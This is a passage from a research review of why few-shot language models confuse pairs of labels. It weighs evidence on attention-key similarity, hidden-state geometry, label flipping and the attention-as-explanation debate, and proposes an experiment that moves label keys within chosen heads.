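After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the target position, called the final hidden state, with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Write h for the final hidden state and u₁ and u₂ for the output vectors of two label words. The log odds of the two labels are

log [P(label 1) / P(label 2)] = h·(u₁ − u₂)

The choice between the labels therefore depends only on the component of h along u₁ − u₂. Suppose u₁ − u₂ is (1, 0), the final hidden states of two entity questions are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and those of two description questions are (1, −3) and (−1, −3). The second component separates the categories perfectly, but the log odds are 1 and −1 in both categories, so the AUC is 0.5.

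Cho and colleagues argue that this is a common problem, because nothing guarantees that the label words a person picks have output vectors that differ in the right direction. Their alternative, Hidden Calibration, averages the final hidden states of 16 labelled examples per category and assigns a new text to the category with the nearest average. It did about 20% better than the strongest alternative across six models and ten datasets. The alternatives had the same labelled examples, but a method that only adjusts a few label probabilities can't learn much from them.

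For each pair of categories, they also plotted how each category's texts were distributed along the direction a method uses, and measured the area where the two curves overlap. If the categories are equally common, half of this area is the lowest error rate that any decision rule based on that direction can reach. An overlap of 0.6, for example, means an error rate of at least 30%. In GPT2-XL, the overlap was consistently high for the label words and much lower for Hidden Calibration.

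By the log-odds formula, a large overlap along u₁ − u₂ is label confusion described in terms of vectors, so it can't be its cause. The useful finding is that other directions separate the categories better, so the final hidden state often contains information that the label scores don't use.

Similar label keys could produce the same pattern. If the heads that read the labels can't distinguish the labels' keys, they might copy both labels to the target position in similar amounts for every text. The rest of the final hidden state could still reflect the kind of text, and Hidden Calibration would detect this.

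Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, track two properties of the hidden states across layers. Separability is how accurately a simple trained classifier can tell the categories apart. Alignment is how closely the direction that separates them matches u₁ − u₂. They prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed the best separability along any direction, and that it reaches this limit when the best direction matches u₁ − u₂ and no word outside the label set scores higher.

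In Llama 2 70B with eight demonstrations, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment rose later. Without demonstrations, separability was only slightly lower, but accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower. Much of that gap may not come from confusion between labels, because Yang and colleagues counted any answer outside the label set as an error.

They also disabled 10% of the attention heads at a time:

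| Disabled heads | Accuracy | Main effect on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | – |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Almost none |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

Induction heads attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token. At the final colon, they attend to the labels after the earlier colons. An accuracy of 2.50% is far worse than guessing among the labels, so the model must mostly have stopped answering with label words. Again, this does not show whether these heads also help the model choose between labels. If they do, similar label keys could be one reason for poor alignment.

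Testing new label words with the same demonstration texts would help separate the explanations. Changing the words changes u₁ − u₂, so some words should work much better than others if a poor output direction causes the confusion. The choice of words should matter less if the cause is keys that carry the demonstrations' categories.

This explanation is also relevant to the TREC test, which used GPT2-XL, the only model in which anyone has compared label-key distances with confusion. Cho and colleagues report that GPT2-XL, unlike some of their other models, didn't form clearer clusters of hidden states when given more demonstrations, so it may learn unusually little from examples.

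### Similar output vectors

Peng, An and Shang (2025) studied the effects of similar "keys" in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, but their keys are output vectors. A token has one output vector, the same in every prompt, whereas its attention keys differ between heads and layers and can depend on the preceding text. Their results are therefore not evidence about label keys in attention.

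Researchers asked Llama 3 8B to name members of various categories, such as scientists or cities, and examined which tokens it gave high probability at the start of an answer. When asked for black and white animals, for example, a model may rank "P" first because it begins "Panda". This also raises the probability of "Q", since capital letters have similar output vectors, even though few such animals have names that begin with Q.

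To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 1,024 clusters of similar output vectors and looked at the tokens ranked 11th to 100th. In all 12 topics, those that shared a cluster with one of the top ten led to correct answers less often than those that didn't, despite ranking higher on average. The difference in accuracy was largest for astronomical objects (49% against 72%) and smallest for TV channels (60% against 63%).

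In classification, two label words with similar output vectors would get similar scores for most texts. This alone can't lower the AUC, because shrinking the difference between the vectors, u₁ − u₂, without changing its direction leaves the texts in the same order. A small difference in attention can get lost in later layers, but no layer comes after the output scores. Similar output vectors should therefore make a model less confident in its choice between two labels but no worse at ranking the texts, so for label confusion the direction of u₁ − u₂ matters more than its size.

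### Which labels appear in the demonstrations

A few-shot model also picks up from the demonstrations which words count as answers. Liu gave models eight demonstrations that all had the same label. In the main task, the models decided whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. When every label was "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified only 0% to 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they got 51% to 86% right.

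Liu proposes that the model treats the labels it has seen as the complete list of answers. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The position of a label also mattered. Changing one of eight "cat" labels to a correct "dog" label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% in the last demonstration but had no effect in the first.

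Liu used a method called the logit lens, which applies the output vectors to the hidden states of earlier layers, to find out where the error arises in Llama 3.2 1B. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly all the dog descriptions, even when every demonstration had the label "cat". By layer 14, "dog" no longer scored higher for any of them. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

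That conclusion needs another test because Liu scored only dog descriptions. Layers that preferred "dog" for every text would also have scored 100%. With balanced labels, the score on the same descriptions fell from nearly 100% to 49% in the later layers, which is hard to explain if the middle layers had reliably recognised dogs and nothing biased the model towards "cat". Scoring cat descriptions in the same layers would show whether those layers recognised dogs or preferred "dog" for every text.

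There is better evidence that attention contributes to the error. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced prompt.

Similar label keys can't explain this failure, because a prompt in which every label is "cat" contains no "dog" key. The errors also go in one direction, towards the label in the demonstrations. If two labels with similar keys both appear in the prompt, the model should have trouble ranking the texts even when the labels are equally frequent. The TREC prompts contained every label once, so missing or repeated labels can't explain why GPT2-XL confused some pairs of labels more than others, although their order might have contributed.

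### What the label words already mean

The demonstrations can also conflict with the usual meaning of a label. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) uses demonstrations for sentiment tasks that label favourable reviews "NEG" and unfavourable ones "POS". The study covers eight tasks and eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a few examples.

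The main evidence for this is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every experiment. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that had learned the flipped labels perfectly.

The accuracies are more informative. The table shows results for film reviews in SST-2, scored against the true labels.

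| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped example | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

A model would score around 8% if it fully adopted the flipped labels and around 92% if it ignored them. With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time, and its accuracy was still falling. Gemma 3 4B mostly kept to the usual meanings. These models seem to adopt flipped labels slowly and to different degrees, rather than being unable to adopt them.

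A model with an accuracy of 47.4%, about what guessing would give, may still be able to tell the reviews apart. The demonstrations and the label word's meaning favour opposite answers. Since both effects depend on the review, they can cancel out, which lowers the AUC as well as the accuracy. The conflict can therefore cause confusion between the labels rather than a constant preference for one of them. Krishna Kumar measured only the models' answers, so the study doesn't show where in the models the conflict occurs.

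In an ordinary prompt, the demonstrations usually agree with the label words' meanings, so prior meaning causes confusion mainly when two label words overlap in meaning, as "Entity" and "Description" might. Replacing both words with arbitrary symbols should remove this confusion. Confusion from similar keys should remain if the demonstrations make those keys similar. This test requires a model that can learn arbitrary labels, which GPT2-XL could barely do.

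### Unclear categories

Sometimes the problem is in the task, not the model. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a popular collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The collection has 16 categories, such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice", but its creators never published definitions of them. Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria, and their team checked every document over about two years.

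They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. They moved 3,878 letters to other categories, 83.9% of them to memos. Their own criteria describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear, so another team might have drawn it elsewhere.

Scanned cheques show how missing definitions can look like label confusion. They made up 8.8% of the "budget" documents in an early review and 3.8% of the "invoice" documents, and it isn't clear from the two names where they belong. Suppose a model separates all the other documents in these categories perfectly but treats every cheque as a clear case of an invoice. Its AUC for the two categories would be about 0.91. If it instead treated every cheque as a clear case of a budget document, as the new criteria do, its AUC would rise to about 0.96, even though it would be no better at reading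 documents or matching labels.

Larson and Leach also gave four language models the text of each page and a list of the category names, without examples.

| Model | All test pages | Without pages with wrong or doubtful labels | Pages from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 73.5% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 70.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 61.6% | 78.2% |

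Removing pages with wrong or doubtful labels raised accuracy by 4.6 to 5.9 points, so these pages account for only part of the errors. The models did much better on about 1,000 pages that Larson and Leach collected from other sources according to their criteria. These pages may fit their categories more clearly, but they are also more recent and cover only 12 of the 16 categories, so they may be easier for other reasons.

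If unclear categories cause the confusion, models with very different keys should mix up the same pairs, and so should people who see only the names. Defining the labels should also help. In Llama 3, definitions placed after the list of options can't affect the keys of the listed labels, so any improvement would have to come from something other than a change in those keys. In the stance experiments on Snopes, explaining the labels noticeably improved Flan-T5's results with its worst label set but improved Llama 3's very little, which suggests that unclear names were not the main problem for Llama 3.

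TREC may have a similar problem. A person who saw only the names "Entity" and "Description" could reasonably be unsure which one fits "What is an atom?", and one demonstration per category does little to define the boundary.

### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible with key similarity. A constant preference can arise in the same attention head. Overlap in the final hidden state could result from similar keys earlier in the network. The prior meanings of two label words could make confusion worse when their keys are similar.

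Unclear categories and errors in the inference step are more serious alternatives because they could explain the TREC result even if the keys had no effect on the answers. Similar keys would then predict confusion without causing it, so moving the keys apart would do little to reduce it.

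## Testing whether key similarity causes confusion

If similar keys cause confusion, moving two label keys closer together should make a model confuse the labels more, and moving them apart should make it confuse them less. Even a strong correlation between key distance and confusion can't establish that similar keys are the cause, because categories that are close in meaning may have similar keys and also be hard to tell apart for other reasons.

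### Overlap in meaning

Similar questions, such as "What is an atom?" and "What is the fastest fish in the world?", can produce similar label keys when used as demonstrations and similar queries when the model has to classify them. In that case, moving the keys apart would not stop the model from confusing their labels. The label words may add to the confusion, since an atom is also an entity.

Key distance therefore has to predict confusion beyond what the similarity of the label words and of the examples already predicts. A separate language model could score both similarities for every pair of categories. The partial correlation then measures how closely key distance and AUC are related after allowing for distance in meaning. Write r for the correlation between key distance and AUC, and a and b for their correlations with distance in meaning:

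Partial correlation = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If r is 0.60 and both a and b are 0.75, the partial correlation is only 0.09, so meaning accounts for nearly all of the relationship. But if a noisy measure of meaning lowers a and b to 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.38, and key distance seems to matter much more than it does.

A better test would keep the labels and test questions the same, draw new demonstrations many times, and check whether draws with more similar keys give a lower AUC. The meanings of the label words and the difficulty of the questions couldn't explain such a pattern. The demonstrations still could, and ruling them out requires changing the keys directly. For example, an entity question that resembles a description question might make the keys more similar and also mislead the model in a way that doesn't depend on the keys.

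### The dispute over attention as explanation

Changing a label key for the target position affects the answer only through attention weights, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much attention weights explain.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. These networks read a text word by word. Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with how sensitive the output was to that word and with how much the output changed when the word was removed. For film reviews in SST, the average rank correlations were only about 0.4 and 0.33, respectively.

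Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, and a search often found very different weights that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that standard attention weights don't provide meaningful explanations.

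Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search had too much freedom because it picked new weights separately for each text, without evidence that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

In their own tests, they first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. When all words had equal weight, the F1 score for news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't show much about attention. For diabetes diagnoses in hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the networks with eight random seeds and found that attention in some categories varied a lot even without a deliberate search for different weights.

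They then trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked quite well. On the IMDb film reviews, one such network had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69.

Finally, they gave various attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores.

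| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the alternative ones on every dataset except anaemia, so they carry information about which words matter. But this is not evidence that the original network gave its answer because of them.

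The objection about arbitrary weights applies less to an experiment on label keys. If a researcher moves a key and lets the head compute its own weights, the new weights still depend on the query and all the other keys. The check with equal weights applies directly. In a zero-shot prompt, for example, a model that can produce "deny" without attending to the list of options is a poor test case for label keys.

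Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) also pointed out, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, that a token with a large attention weight can contribute almost nothing. Its contribution is the weight multiplied by its value vector, after the head's output projection, and that vector may be very short. They measured the length of this product in BERT, which gives a lot of attention to the marker between two passages. The marker's contribution was small because its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69).

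Wang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to multiply attention by the length of the key vector, but the relevant vector is the transformed value. They also suggest that such factors don't affect AUC. This is true for a single head with fixed demonstrations, where each label's factor is the same for every text, but not for attention summed over heads, because each head has its own factors and these can change how the texts rank.

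### Attention in current models

The networks in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, while current language models have hundreds of attention heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention weights can predict which parts of a prompt a model relies on. They removed random parts of the prompt, measured the change in the probability of the model's response, and learned one coefficient per head to predict that change. They trained on 2,000 examples, with 32 removals each.

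On new texts, the weighted sum of attention predicted the effects about as well as methods that need many removals for every text. This held for Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A simple average over heads did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a similar method for images that also uses each head's attention as a separate feature.

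The same approach might improve the measurement of label keys. A researcher could give more weight to heads whose attention predicts the effect of removing a label, instead of averaging key distances over all heads. The results show that attention can identify influential tokens. But removing a token takes away its value as well as its key, so the results don't show that changing the attention alone would change the answer.

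Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head to test whether this would help models use earlier text. With a constant of 2, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B didn't improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, and Llama 3.2 3B seemed to get worse, though this result comes from only two random seeds.

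Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence is fairly weak. Adding 2 to a score should multiply a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to the unchanged tokens, so a rise of at most 24% is surprisingly small unless the tokens already received most of the attention. Dangal and Shakya also checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and they changed every head at once, which could mix helpful effects with harmful ones.

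More selective interventions, such as the attention swap by Sun and colleagues, have had much larger effects. An experiment on label keys should therefore target particular heads too.

### Why anchor re-weighting isn't a test of key similarity

Wang and colleagues came closest to intervening on attention to labels with anchor re-weighting, which multiplies the attention weight from the target position to label i by exp(βᵢ), with a separate βᵢ for each head in each layer. They trained these βᵢ values on four extra examples per category and left the rest of GPT2-XL unchanged.

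Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. When the extra examples were instead used as additional demonstrations, it fell to 46.9%, although AGNews had room for only three per category. The gain is good evidence that attention to labels can affect the answers.

But the method doesn't change the label keys. For two labels i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights becomes

(kᵢ − kⱼ)·q/√d + βᵢ − βⱼ

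The added term is the same for every text, so it doesn't change how a single head ranks the texts. If two keys are so similar that the head can't distinguish the labels, no choice of βᵢ and βⱼ will make that head distinguish them.

The full model could still become better at distinguishing the labels, because the constants can raise the weights of both labels in a head that separates the categories well and lower them in a head that doesn't. They can also remove a constant preference for one label. Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than pairwise AUC for this experiment, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from each effect.

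It's also unclear how much of the reduction in errors depended on the label words. For a task with two labels, the method trains 2,400 constants on eight examples. Training as many constants on attention to other words would have been a useful comparison. Even if the label words were essential, reducing errors without moving the keys can't show that similar keys caused those errors.

### Moving the vectors that link names to places

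An experiment on a different task comes closer to testing the effect of distance. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages about two people, such as one where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of the people lived in. To answer, the model must track which name belongs with which country.

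They found that LLaMA-30B does this by adding a similar marker, called a binding vector, to the representations of a name and its country. They estimated the difference between the first and second markers by averaging over 500 passages, and used this difference to swap the markers on the countries. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they swapped the markers on both the names and the countries, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

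Feng and Steinhardt used LLaMA-13B to test how the distance between the two markers affects accuracy. They first erased the difference between the markers, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors, keeping one person's fixed and moving the other's across a two-dimensional grid. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the vectors were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. Their accuracy measure corrected for the model's preference for particular answers, so the low accuracy reflects confusion between the two people.

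This shows that nearby vectors can cause confusion in a language model, but it is only an analogy for the proposal about label keys and doesn't test it. The intervention changed the representations that enter each layer, and attention heads compute both keys and values from these, so the confusion could have come from either. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads might compare the binding vectors, but call this speculation. Binding vectors also mark which items belong together, whereas a label key in a few-shot prompt mainly reflects an example's category.

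In the most similar task tested, a 13-billion-parameter model used a different mechanism. It had to classify film reviews using options such as "A: Positive" and "C: Negative", listed before the review. Replacing the representations of each option's last two tokens with those from a prompt with the letters swapped was enough to change the answer almost completely, although those tokens were the same in both prompts. The model apparently stored each option's letter and meaning together instead of giving both a shared marker.

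In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) listed the contents of seven boxes in each prompt and asked Llama 2 7B about the first box. They moved the representation of that box's name in the question along a single direction by increasing amounts. As they moved it further, the answer changed from the coffee in the first box to the stone in the second, then to the map in the third and so on.

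The direction represents a box's place in the list, so neighbouring boxes have the closest representations. Some steps along it left the answer unchanged, and others skipped a box. A gradual change can therefore have a sudden effect, so experiments on label keys should test several distances, not just one large one.

### Moving one label key towards another

A direct test would change only the keys, and only in heads that earlier experiments have shown to select labels. The researcher should choose these heads with one set of demonstrations and questions and run the test with another. In each chosen head, the key of label i moves towards the key of label j, while both values stay the same:

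kᵢ(α) = kᵢ + α(kⱼ − kᵢ)

At α = 0, nothing changes, and at α = 1, the two keys are identical. For any query q, the attention-score gap becomes

q·(kᵢ(α) − kⱼ) = (1 − α) q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)

Setting α to 0.5 therefore halves the gap for every text, which also halves the query-weighted distance D. In a model with rotary encoding, this holds only if the researcher moves the keys after they are rotated. If several query heads share a key, each head needs its own copy so that the change affects only the chosen heads. With several demonstrations per label, the researcher can move each key of one label towards a matching key of the other.

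The measure of success would be the pairwise AUC of the model's final probabilities. The AUC of a single head's gap would be useless because it stays the same until α reaches 1, then drops to 0.5. The model's AUC can fall earlier if unrelated variation from elsewhere obscures the smaller gap.

The example in the table assumes that the model's scores for two categories follow normal distributions whose averages start two standard deviations apart, and that all the variation within each category comes from outside the edited heads.

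| α | AUC if the edited heads provide all the separation | AUC if they provide half | AUC if they provide none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Moving a key also changes how much attention its label gets on average. If "Description" usually gets far more attention than "Entity", moving the "Entity" key towards the "Description" key will draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. The researcher could avoid this by editing the attention scores instead, keeping each label's average score the same and reducing only how much the gap between the two labels' scores varies from text to text.

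#### Controls

The simplest control, moving the key by the same distance in a random direction, may be too easy a comparison. In a head with 64 components, a random vector typically has only about an eighth of its length along any given direction. If the queries vary mainly in one direction, a random change will hardly affect how attention differs between texts. A fairer control would scale the random change until it alters the label's attention scores by as much, on average, as the real change does.

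Making the same change in an equal number of unrelated heads, preferably in the same layers, would show whether the choice of heads matters. The other label pairs provide a further check, because moving the key for "Entity" towards the key for "Description" should reduce the AUC for that pair much more than the AUC for "Person" and "Number", whose keys do not move.

#### Separating the keys of a confused pair

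Even a large drop in AUC would show only that similar keys can cause confusion, not that they cause the errors a model already makes. To show that, the researcher has to start with a pair of labels that the model confuses, move their keys apart and see whether the AUC rises.

A negative α widens the gap. At α = −1, for example, the gap doubles for every text. But this enlarges useful and useless differences by the same factor. If the gap depends on the question's length rather than its category, doubling it could make the errors worse. In that case, if the results didn't improve, that would show only that this direction was wrong.

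The researcher could instead separate the keys along the direction in which the head's queries differ most between the two categories. Finding that direction requires labelled questions, so the change adds information that the model didn't have. The researcher must therefore test on questions that weren't used to find the direction, and check that the same procedure with randomly shuffled category labels gives no improvement.

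A more natural option is to take keys from other prompts, since some demonstrations will give "Entity" and "Description" more distinct keys than others. A researcher could insert the more distinct keys into a prompt that produces many errors and leave that prompt's values unchanged. The key swaps in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* changed where heads attended, but no published study seems to have used such swaps to reduce confusion between labels.

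### What the possible results would mean

| Bringing the keys together | Separating the keys of a confused pair | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC falls, but not in the controls | AUC rises, but not in the controls | Similar keys cause some of the model's confusion |
| AUC falls, but not in the controls | No change | The heads use the keys, but the existing errors have another cause, such as similar queries |
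| AUC falls about equally in the controls | AUC doesn't rise | The intervention damages the model in a general way |
| No change | No change | The answer doesn't depend on these keys, or other parts of the model make up for the change |

The first result would support Wang and colleagues' explanation, at least for the tested model and task. Its importance would depend on the size of the effect. If separating the keys raised a pair's AUC only from 0.70 to 0.72, most of the confusion would have to come from other causes.

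The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because other heads may carry the same information, or later layers may restore the answer after the edit. Later layers seemed to compensate in this way in Chinchilla, and Gao and Gao found a large effect only when they disabled many heads together. The researcher should therefore edit the chosen heads together as well as one at a time.

To measure how later layers respond to the change, the researcher could run the test once with those layers reacting normally and once with their outputs fixed at their values from before the change. Only the direct effect of the edited heads could reach the answer in the run with fixed outputs. If the AUC fell only in that run, the keys in those heads would matter, but the model could compensate for the change.

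Compensation can hide a real effect, but the intervention can also create a false one by producing unnatural activations. When α is between 0 and 1, the moved key can't produce an extreme attention score by itself, because its score lies between those of the two original keys. But changing many heads at once may send later layers a mixture of values that never occurs in normal use. Negative values of α are riskier because they push scores beyond the original range. A sudden rise in answers outside the label set would be one warning sign. Unnatural activations would be less of a concern if small changes and keys from real prompts had the same effect as large artificial changes.

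The test could also miss matching at the question tokens, before the target position. Changing the keys only for the target position would leave this earlier matching intact. Changing them for every token after the labels would block it but disturb more of the model. Trying both versions would show how much the earlier matching matters.

The same experiment would work in a zero-shot prompt. For Llama 3, the researcher could move the key of "support" towards that of "deny", and also try the keys at the punctuation marks after these words. For Flan-T5, the keys can change with each text, so the researcher would have to repeat the calculation for each one.
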